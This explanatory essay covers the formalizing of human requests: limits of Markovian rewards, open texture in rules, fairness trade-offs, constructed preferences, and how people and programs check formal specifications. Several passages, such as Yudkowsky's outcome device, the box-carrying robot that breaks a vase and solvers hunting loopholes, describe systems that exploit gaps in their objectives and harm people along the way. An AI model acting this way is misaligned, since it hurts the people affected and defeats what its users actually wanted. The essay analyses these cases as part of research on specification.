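Much of what gets lost when requests are formalized is ordinary information that the stakeholder could have supplied if asked. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, had language models translate 500 written requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how measurements change over time. Strong models got about 89% right at the first attempt. Accuracy rose to between 98.0% and 99.2% when the system restated each formula in plain language and revised it after corrections. With help, the models could therefore formalize nearly all of these requirements correctly.

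People who say that human wishes resist formalization often confuse three claims: that the chosen formal language cannot express the intent, that the language can express it but nobody knows the right formula, and that there is no settled intent for a formula to match. Confusing these claims leads to the wrong remedy. A richer language won't help a council that hasn't decided what it wants. If a request is already clear but an engineer's reward function cannot express it, more consultation won't help.

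### The same route on both legs

Suppose a courier firm wants its delivery robot to "take the same route on both legs, either will do". A left road and a right road connect the depot with a shop, so there are four possible round trips. The firm accepts left-left and right-right but rejects left-right and right-left.

The engineer gives the robot one reward for each choice: *a*(left) or *a*(right) on the way out, and *b*(left) or *b*(right) on the way back. Researchers call such a reward Markovian, which means that it depends on the present situation and action but not on anything earlier. The robot maximizes the sum. For left-left to beat left-right,

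*a*(left) + *b*(left) > *a*(left) + *b*(right), so *b*(left) > *b*(right)

For right-right to beat right-left,

*a*(right) + *b*(right) > *a*(right) + *b*(left), so *b*(right) > *b*(left)

These conclusions contradict each other, so no numbers will work. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks both values of *b* by the same factor.

The contradiction disappears if the robot's record of its situation at the shop includes the road it took to get there. The engineer can then give 1 point for returning by the same road and 0 for returning by the other, which rewards only the two acceptable trips.

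Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give essentially this example with the labels swapped, so that the agent must choose differently the second time. They also mention a grid in which an agent may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction. When they generated random tasks in very small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markovian reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or shows that none exists, so an engineer can sometimes detect the problem before training.

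A Markovian reward can always produce one acceptable behaviour, but that may not be enough to meet the firm's request. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a method, which is to award +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. The engineer could use it to reward the left road on both legs. But that drops the words "either will do", which matter if roadworks close the left road in the morning. The robot then goes out on the right and, if the left road has reopened, comes back on the left, which the firm wanted to rule out.

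Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that a reward can make any single fixed behaviour optimal. But they argue that agents in complex environments seldom find the optimal behaviour, so a good reward also has to rank imperfect behaviours correctly.

Memory solves the route problem easily because the robot has to remember only one choice. A reward that could depend on everything the robot has done would be far harder to learn from, since twenty choices between two roads already produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories.

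### Caution and keeping a way back

Attitudes to risk can produce a similar contradiction. Suppose a robot might deliver one crate of medicine to a clinic in the morning and another in the afternoon. The clinic values one crate at 10 and two at 14, so it prefers one crate for certain to an even chance of two or none, which is worth 7 on average. The afternoon crate should therefore earn 10 points if the morning delivery failed and 4 if it succeeded, but a reward that ignores the morning delivery has to be the same in both cases.

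Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for the discount factors that engineers normally use. They also show that a single reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum, which rules out ranking the goals or setting minimum levels for them, except in trivial cases.

Not everyone accepts that this is a serious limit. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes its opponents, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, as writing that a single reward signal can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Skalse and Abate concede that such a reward can exist if every history leads to a different situation, as it does once the robot's record includes the morning's delivery. But the designer then needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail in a different environment.

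The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start" concerns what a robot could do, while an ordinary reward depends on what it does. In a familiar building, an engineer can list the rooms that have no way back and penalize the robot for entering them, but an engineer who doesn't know the building can't write that list. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for each known environment, but that in general no single reward works in all of them.

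Richer languages solve some of these problems. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines, which track selected past events and change the reward accordingly. A reward machine that records the outbound road would be enough for the courier firm. Linear temporal logic states conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

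No formal language is best for every purpose. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an agent's objective and concludes that none is both easy to optimize with current techniques and able to express everything the others can. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. For instance, a reward machine can give partial credit, while a temporal logic formula is either true or false of a whole run.

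Each of these results concerns a particular language, so a claim that an intent is "inexpressible" should name the language. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, even with memory, a reward can represent only goals that someone can compare and trade off against one another. If a council refuses to rank a historic church against a faster bus line, no reward can reproduce that refusal, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

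### Vehicles in the park

Even with a language that can express anything, somebody has to find the right formula. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most words for things in the world have "open texture". According to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how a word applies in all possible situations, because nobody can imagine them all. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists Waismann's examples, which include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold.

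According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. Stockholm made "near" more precise by setting a distance along the city's pedestrian and cycle paths. But that distance doesn't settle whether a footbridge that opens only in summer counts as part of a child's route to school. The city could add a rule about seasonal bridges, but that wouldn't settle whether a path that floods every few weeks counts.

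The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought this idea into law. In a 1958 debate, he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example to show that rules have a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, such as roller skates.

Hart's American opponent, Lon Fuller, asked whether a rule banning vehicles from a park would stop local people from mounting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal there as a memorial. If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and an engine, the program will forbid the memorial. Fuller argued that people apply such a rule by considering its purpose. They exclude a noisy car without hesitation because it would defeat the rule whether the aim was quiet or pedestrian safety.

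People don't rely on purpose consistently when they interpret rules, so the programmer can't simply formalize the purpose instead. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports experiments in which moral purposes affected how people interpreted rules when conditions favoured spontaneous judgments. Under more analytic conditions, people kept closer to the text.

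Open texture can therefore mean either that the formula is unknown or that the intent is unsettled. If everyone on the park council would accept the memorial truck on seeing it, their intent already covers it, and the programmer just didn't anticipate it. If they would disagree, or change their minds when asked to think analytically, the council has no settled intent. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related criticism that Waismann doesn't adequately separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge.

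Memorial trucks are rare, so a park can reasonably leave them to its keeper. This reasoning is weaker for a solver or a learning agent, which may search for unusual solutions precisely because they score well.

### Exceptions too obvious to mention

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an extreme case of such a search, a device that makes a specified outcome happen by any physically possible means. Its user, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre. A gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a rule against explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

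The user didn't mention these outcomes because nobody planning a rescue would consider them. Each new rule excludes one bad outcome and leaves the others, so the request turns into a list of the user's judgments about every possible course of events. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description could contain all these judgments, but argues that it would be very long, so in practice nobody can write it out.

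The device has almost unlimited power, so the argument is less relevant to weaker systems. The more a machine can do, the more exceptions its instructions need. A robot that can only walk and open doors, for example, doesn't need a rule against blowing up gas mains.

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Nobody has to write the list by hand if a language model can recognize bad outcomes about as well as an average person, and Barnett argued that GPT-4 nearly could. A program that queries the model about each outcome would then be a usable formula, even if no human could read it.

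In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky says its point was how much information a system would need to have among its own goals, and never whether an AI could understand or predict human values. Barnett addresses a different question. If the question is only whether anyone can produce an adequate formula, Barnett's argument is strong, and today's models make it stronger. But the argument doesn't settle whether a model's judgments match those of a particular stakeholder. For example, GPT-5 penalized a simulated humanoid for pushing a box with its torso, though the person waiting for the box might not have minded.

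### How much to write down

A short request works between people because the listener fills in the rest. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, examine when this saves effort and when a formal language is better. They distinguish a speaker who doesn't care about a detail from one who cares but expects the listener to infer it. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" will accept many results, while someone who asks for "professional styling" will reject some results that fit that description.

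Their main theorem compares the length of two descriptions. Let *H* be the information needed to describe one output completely, and *R* the extra length that the formal language adds. The formal description then has length *H* + *R*. Let σ be the amount of information about the imagined output that an acceptable result must preserve, and Δ the extra cost of using an all-purpose language in a specialized field. A natural-language description needs at least σ + Δ, so it cannot be shorter once σ reaches

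σ* = *H* + *R* − Δ

For example, with *H* = 100, *R* = 10 and Δ = 30, the formal description has length 110 and the threshold is 80. A loose request with σ = 20 might need only 50 in English. A strict one with σ = 90 needs at least 120 in English, so the formal description is shorter. This matches experience with image generators. The prompt "a cat" is enough for someone who wants any cat, but an artist with an exact picture in mind would do better to draw it.

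The theorem is less useful for deciding whether to write constraints. It treats the output, such as finished code or a grid of pixels, as the formal description, so the description always determines every detail. A constraint can be completely formal and still leave choices open. For example, the rule that each nurse works three weekend shifts allows 369,600 rosters. The theorem also measures how long a message must be, not how hard it is to know what the message should contain.

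### Learning from examples and from the stated reward

If people can recognize a good result but can't define one, a program can try to learn a formula for it from their judgments or demonstrations. Subramani and colleagues mention a system that learned a reward for backflips, which are easy to judge on video but hard to describe in code.

A program that learns from examples is still limited by the language in which it represents what it learns. Many reward-learning methods assume a Markovian reward. If the courier firm labels left-left and right-right as good and the other two trips as bad, such a method cannot fit all four labels, however many examples it gets. Examples also contain no information about situations they don't include.

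Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address that second problem by treating the reward an engineer writes as evidence of what the engineer wants. They assume that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The probability that an engineer with true reward *r* writes the stated reward *s* is proportional to

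exp(β × *V*)

where *V* is the average true reward of the behaviour that *s* produces in the training environment, and β is larger for a more competent engineer. The robot combines this with its starting assumptions and works backwards, from the stated reward to the true rewards that could plausibly lie behind it.

In their example, an engineer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct path takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 8. The stated reward has no term for lava, so a robot that takes it literally chooses the direct path.

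| True value of a lava square | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −20 | −24 | −8 |

There was no lava in training, so all three values would have produced the same behaviour there. The stated reward therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the others. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −24 and −8, and takes the detour.

In simple simulated worlds, this method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava. It did less well when the stated reward depended on a program that first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classification step made it harder to infer the possible true rewards.

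Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the method's limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. The method also represents rewards as weighted sums of features, and the robot's starting assumptions must include something close to the true reward. They suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the engineer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method so that the engineer can write a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot infers a common aim from all of them.

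Inverse reward design helps when an intent exists but nobody has fully written it down. It assumes a single true reward, so it has nothing to infer when the people behind the request want different things.

### Contested goals and fairness

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that many public policy problems are "wicked", meaning they have no definitive formulation. How someone describes such a problem depends on the solution they favour. A person who thinks poverty comes from a lack of skills will call it an education problem, while one who thinks it comes from a weak regional economy will call it an investment problem. Rittel and Webber also held that groups with different values judge solutions to such problems as better or worse, rather than true or false.

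Governments still regularly write formulas for important matters such as taxes and benefits. The usual explanation is that a vote or a minister's decision can settle which formula applies without settling what everyone wants. A programmer can then check the code against that decision. But nobody can find the right decision by studying the original request more closely, because the disagreement was there from the start.

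Fairness is a good test case because its competing definitions are simple formulas. Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to flag claimants for investigation in two districts with 100 claimants each. Fifty claimants in North and 20 in South have been overpaid.

| | North | South | South, with North's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
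| Correctly paid claimants flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of overpaid claimants caught | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of correctly paid claimants flagged | 20% | 5% | 20% |

In the first two columns, the program catches the same share of overpayments in both districts, and its flags are equally reliable. But a correctly paid claimant in North is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in South. In the last column, the program equalizes that risk by flagging more people in South, and half of its flags there are wrong.

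Better programming cannot remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of claimants who were overpaid, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *t* the share of overpaid claimants whom the program catches. The share of correctly paid people it flags is then

*f* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *t*

Suppose the program's flags are equally likely to be correct in both districts, and it catches the same share of true cases in each. If the districts have different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the program makes no false alarms or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), with exceptions for perfect prediction and for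 groups with equal base rates.

Both proofs followed a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk label. The program's maker answered that its scores were equally reliable for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also true.

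The proofs show a conflict between formulas, not between people, so they pose no difficulty for an official who cares only about false alarms. They matter when a request for a "fair" program comes from people who want different properties, or from one person who wants them all. Those involved may change their minds when they see the table, but until they agree or somebody with authority decides, there is no settled intent to formalize.

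*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on welfare economics to argue that people's assessments of their own well-being do not by themselves add up to a coherent measure of what is good for society. Any such measure also requires collective judgments about which values to pursue, and these will conflict with some people's values.

### Preferences that form on seeing the options

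Even one person may have no settled preference before seeing the options. In a 1996 study called *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some saw only one of two dictionaries, and others saw both.

| Dictionary | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
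| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries together, they can compare the numbers of entries, and the dictionary that drew the lower offer on its own now draws the higher one.

This result alone doesn't prove that people construct their preferences on the spot. Those who saw one dictionary may have preferred more entries all along but lacked useful information that the comparison supplied. Missing information is a weaker explanation for what Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one, even though they had the same information both times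 and only the form of the question changed.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, but in 1979 they found the same preference reversals with real money at stake. Plott later proposed that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. Some evidence supports this, since experienced traders show some of these inconsistencies less than beginners. Practice is less likely to help a patient who chooses an operation once or a parent who chooses a child's first school.

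Whether people discover a preference or construct it matters for formalization. Wagner and colleagues describe "latent preferences", which speakers discover when a result shows them that they care about some property. Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, report that people who use image generators often clarify their goals by generating a picture and revising the request in response. A record of the session can't show whether they discovered a preference or formed one during it. A researcher could test this by changing the order or format of the options. If people make the same choice each time, they probably discovered the preference, and its formula was merely unknown. If their choice changes with the presentation, their intent was unsettled.

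In the second case, the definition of intent as what a stakeholder would accept on seeing the outcomes becomes ambiguous, because what they would accept depends on how the outcomes are presented. A designer who decides which schedules to show first therefore has some influence over what people end up wanting. AI research often overlooks this problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

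### Leaving gaps on purpose

People who write contracts face all these problems and rarely try to solve them in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean this seemingly complete promise to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts leave such things out because nobody thinks of every case, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to check whether some conditions hold. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or have a court fill it once they know more.

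Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. They compare a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a worker paid for each box. Neither the reward nor the contract mentions vases. If a vase later stands in the way, the robot may knock it over, while the worker walks around it. Law and custom add implied terms to the worker's contract, and breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

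Adding a rule about vases to the reward would not be enough, because whether the worker should break the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should break it if that saves time. If the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it would harm their recovery, perhaps the worker should not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers can build a community's norms into a machine once and for all. They want machines that can consult norms from outside the reward, as the worker does. *Law Informs Code* (2022) likewise proposes that AI systems learn from how law keeps people's dealings aligned despite ambiguity.

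Contract theory also suggests a more immediate remedy, rewarding measurable results less strongly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, because bonuses for scores draw effort away from creative problem-solving and other things that tests don't measure. Similarly, the designer of a reward function could give less weight to speed, or leave it out, if the reward has no reliable term for consideration towards other people.

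Officials adopt fixed rules partly to prevent favouritism and inconsistent decisions, and leaving discretion to a machine can bring both back. Someone must also have the authority to fill the gaps, so where people disagree about a goal, leaving the specification incomplete may only postpone their dispute until the system is in use. A gap is also useful only if the machine can detect it. A worker who sees the vase can stop and ask, but a solver accepts any solution its constraints don't forbid.

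## Checks that ask the person who made the request

Once a formalization exists, the analyst can show it to the person who made the request and ask whether it is right. This isn't possible in an interview before modelling, because there is nothing to inspect yet. Suppose the head nurse asked for 12 weekend shifts to be shared "fairly" and meant that the split should take contracts into account, but the analyst required every nurse to work the same number. The analyst could show the head nurse four different things.

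| What the analyst shows | What the head nurse sees | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | *x*₁ + … + *x*₁₂ = 3 for each nurse | Only to someone who can read it |
| A translation back into words | "Weekend shifts are shared evenly" | Perhaps not, since "evenly" could mean in proportion to hours |
| A concrete example | "Would 4 shifts each for Ana and Ben and 2 each for Carla and Dev be acceptable?" | Yes, because the head nurse accepts a roster that the formula forbids |
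| The finished roster | A name beside each of the 12 shifts | Yes, if the head nurse counts the shifts |

The solver returns only rosters that the specification allows. If it returns a bad one, the head nurse can tell that the specification is too loose. But the head nurse never sees the good rosters that the specification excludes, so to find those, the analyst has to describe a roster it forbids and ask whether that roster would be acceptable.

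### Reading the formula

Robotics researchers often write that people can check a robot's instructions when they are written in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw maps of a capture-the-flag game with specifications of how the blue team could move. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. Participants were right 45% of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

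The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Participants usually approved specifications, even those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The game was new to everyone, and real operators know their systems better, so the 45% isn't an estimate for practical use. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because a reviewer's main job is to catch bad specifications.

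One possible remedy is practice with examples. In *STL*, a follow-up with 55 participants, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some people draw routes before judging whether a specification was valid. They had to draw three winning routes that met the specification to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one group, the software rejected any route that broke the specification.

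| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work roughly doubled the time but didn't significantly improve accuracy. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The exercise lasted only one session, and longer training might help more.

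The drawings suggest why practice did so little. For invalid specifications, participants drew correct routes more often when they gave the wrong answer than when they gave the right one. They may have taken the winning routes they drew as proof that the specification was valid, but three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. One participant described the more promising approach of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the specification would prevent it.

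Some mistakes come from the notation itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course, and researchers who had seen the notation before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

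| Participants | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the condition "the red light is off" applies only to the first moment. Other errors were subtler, such as when one researcher translated "the red light is on in exactly one state" into a formula that means "at some point red is on, and after that it is always off". That formula also allows the light to flash several times before it stays off.

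Programmers have similar trouble with conditions in ordinary code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with documentation and an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the output. The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

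An assertion counted as incorrect if it was too strict, meaning that it rejected at least one correct output. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but an incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. In separate sessions, ten developers explained their reasoning, and many compared the parts of an assertion directly with the documentation. Developers who check this way can easily miss an error that appears only when they work through a case.

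Older language models wrote these assertions, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot, and reviewers who rarely see one may become less careful.

Expert reading can still find errors that other checks miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions, part by part. Nine of the 14 wrong specifications were found only in this review, after a proof about the wrong statement had already succeeded. But experts also miss errors. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled the specification for shared elements "strong", even though an empty list always satisfies it.

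### Translating the formula back into words

People who can't read a formula may still recognize a mistake in it when it is translated into plain language. In the system that Ye and Yin tested, a user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The first formula requires only that the blind be closed at some moment during those 5 minutes. The system translates this back as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", the user objects, and the next formula is correct.

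When the researchers replaced these corrections with a bare message that the formula was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points, depending on the language model. However, the tests used an automated judge in place of the user.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, and in 202 of them (72%) the user accepted a formula. The acceptance rate ranged from 7.5% with the weakest language model to 100% with one of the stronger ones. Users can accept a wrong formula, so these rates don't measure correctness. In a separate audit, experts found only 5 errors in 634 accepted specifications. This is encouraging, but real users accepted at most 202 of those specifications, so most must have come from tests with the automated judge.

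Translating a formula into words can also hide the error it should reveal. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone may translate "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without understanding the formula. The English sentence fits the correct meaning and two common misreadings.

| What the lights do | Correct meaning of "until" | Misreading: green may never come on | Misreading: red must go off when green comes on |
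|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then green alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Red forever, never green | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Red, then both forever | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

About half of the 57 students made the first of these mistakes. A user who makes the same mistake would approve the English sentence and be surprised when the system rejects a light that stays red forever. Greenman and colleagues therefore also asked whether particular sequences of lights satisfied a formula. The second row reveals the first misreading, and the third reveals the other.

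The risk is greater if the translator has seen the original request, because the translator may repeat its wording. If a head nurse asks for "fair" weekends and the translation says "weekends are shared fairly", the head nurse can't tell what the formula requires. In *claimcheck* (2026), a language model translated formal specifications back into words, and an automated judge compared the results with the requirements. The share of mismatches the judge caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower when the translator could also see the requirement.

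Kaufman and colleagues found no overall benefit from explaining assertions in words. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. Ye and Yin's results look much better, but their user sessions counted acceptance, while Kaufman and colleagues counted correct judgments of the code. A translation probably helps most when it openly contradicts the request, as "at some point" contradicts "remain closed", and least when the error is in a detail it leaves out.

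### Asking about a case where programs disagree

TiCoder avoids both formulas and translations by asking about particular inputs and outputs. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced the method for code that language models write:

1. A language model writes several programs for the request, along with several tests. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output.
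2. TiCoder runs every program on every test.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the programs that contradict the answer, then asks about another test or presents the remaining programs.

If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

*s* = min(*p*, *f*) ÷ max(*p*, *f*)

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program to "remove duplicates", and the model writes four different programs. A test gets a score of 1 if either answer from the user would eliminate half of the programs, and a score of 0 if it can't separate them.

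| Program | Result for [1, 2, 3] | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Result for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1] |
| Keeps one copy of each and sorts the list | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3] |
| Removes every number that occurs more than once (two programs) | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 3, 4] | [1] |

A test with [1, 2, 3, 4] as the output for the second input scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1. One with [3, 1] for the third scores 1 ÷ 3, and one with [1, 2, 3] for the first scores 0. TiCoder therefore asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4]. It discards the first two programs if the user says no and the last two if the user says yes. After a yes, a question about [3, 1, 3] can then settle whether to sort the list. The user doesn't have to read any code or notice in advance that the request is ambiguous.

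A user can also answer that the result is undefined, for instance when a test takes the average of an empty list, in which case TiCoder discards nothing.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with 15 programmers. In each of three short tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs, while the others first asked the participant about two tests and discarded programs based on the answers.

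| Assistant | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds |
| User says whether a proposed output is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| User supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either form of TiCoder.

Supplying the correct output can be hard. In one task, participants were asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have agreed with 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, although participants did reject wrong outputs in another task.

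Nine of the study's 15 participants came from academia, although Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. The researchers chose tests beforehand that would each catch one or two of the faulty programs, so part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to examine. They also gave the participants task descriptions to work from. The study is therefore better evidence of how well people find a program that does a known job than of whether TiCoder can uncover what they want.

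Larger tests used a reference solution to simulate the user's answers. In these tests, supplying the output worked better than answering yes or no, because it gives TiCoder more information and the simulated user never makes a mistake. Real participants, however, did better on average with yes-or-no questions. Other results from simulated users, including those for InterOPT and AMAO, may therefore not hold for real users.

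Examples can help people check formulas too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the use of STL Debugger, a tool that generates and plots example behaviours for a formula. The researchers found it useful for discovering where their formulas for dangerous traffic situations differed from what they meant, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is their own experience, not a controlled comparison.

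### Cases and people left out

A person can judge only the cases they are shown. If all four programs had sorted the list, they would have returned every result in the same order, and TiCoder would not have prompted the user about it. Programs generated by language models may well share such assumptions. Lahiri notes that generating enough different programs also becomes resource-intensive for larger tasks.

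Whether a check finds a problem can depend on the example used. An Australian official who tried income averaging on someone who worked steadily all year would have found nothing wrong, but would have seen the problem by trying it on Mia, who worked for only half the year. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for edge cases, such as robot routes that only just meet a specification. They didn't test this, and somebody would still have to judge whether each route was acceptable.

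Like the interview tools, these checks rely on whoever made the request, so at Gap they might not have reached the part-timers. An agency could also show draft decisions to a sample of the people affected, such as the Gothenburg parents who quickly spotted the wrong school placements. But some people would object even to a correct decision, because a popular school can't take everyone. The agency would have to separate evidence of a mistake from disagreement with the policy.

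People who are asked may also approve too readily, as they did in the capture-the-flag and assertion studies. Siu and colleagues propose asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. For example, the analyst could ask the head nurse whether the four nurses should work 3, 3, 3 and 3 weekend shifts or 4, 4, 2 and 2. The head nurse would then have to make a decision, but also needs a way to answer "neither", since both options may be wrong.

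An organization can measure how often its reviewers approve faulty specifications by planting known errors in some of the specifications they check. If the reviewers catch only half of these errors, their approval of the other specifications is weak evidence that those are correct.

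## Checks that run without asking anyone

People check specifications slowly and approve many faulty ones, so researchers have also developed checks that need no human answer. A program can run them on every new model, including the many that no expert will read. The right answer is usually unknown, so these checks instead compare the model with the written description, the solver's behaviour, known examples or further attempts at the same formalization.

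### Changing a number and solving again

If a model contains a storage limit, its answer should get much worse when the storage almost disappears. Lian and colleagues' system, ReLoop, uses this idea to find missing parts of a model. A language model reads the description and lists up to ten constraints and up to ten costs or revenues that the model should contain, along with the numbers that govern them. ReLoop then multiplies one of these numbers by 0.001 if it is a capacity or cost, or by 100 if it is a demand or revenue, and solves the model again.

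If *z* is the original optimal value and *z*′ the new one, the relative change is

*r* = |*z*′ − *z*| ÷ |*z*|

If *r* is below 5%, ReLoop warns that the part is probably missing, and the language model tries to repair the code. If *r* is between 5% and 30%, ReLoop records the result as uncertain and leaves the code alone. ReLoop treats a larger change, or a constraint test that makes the optimization model infeasible, as evidence that the part is present.

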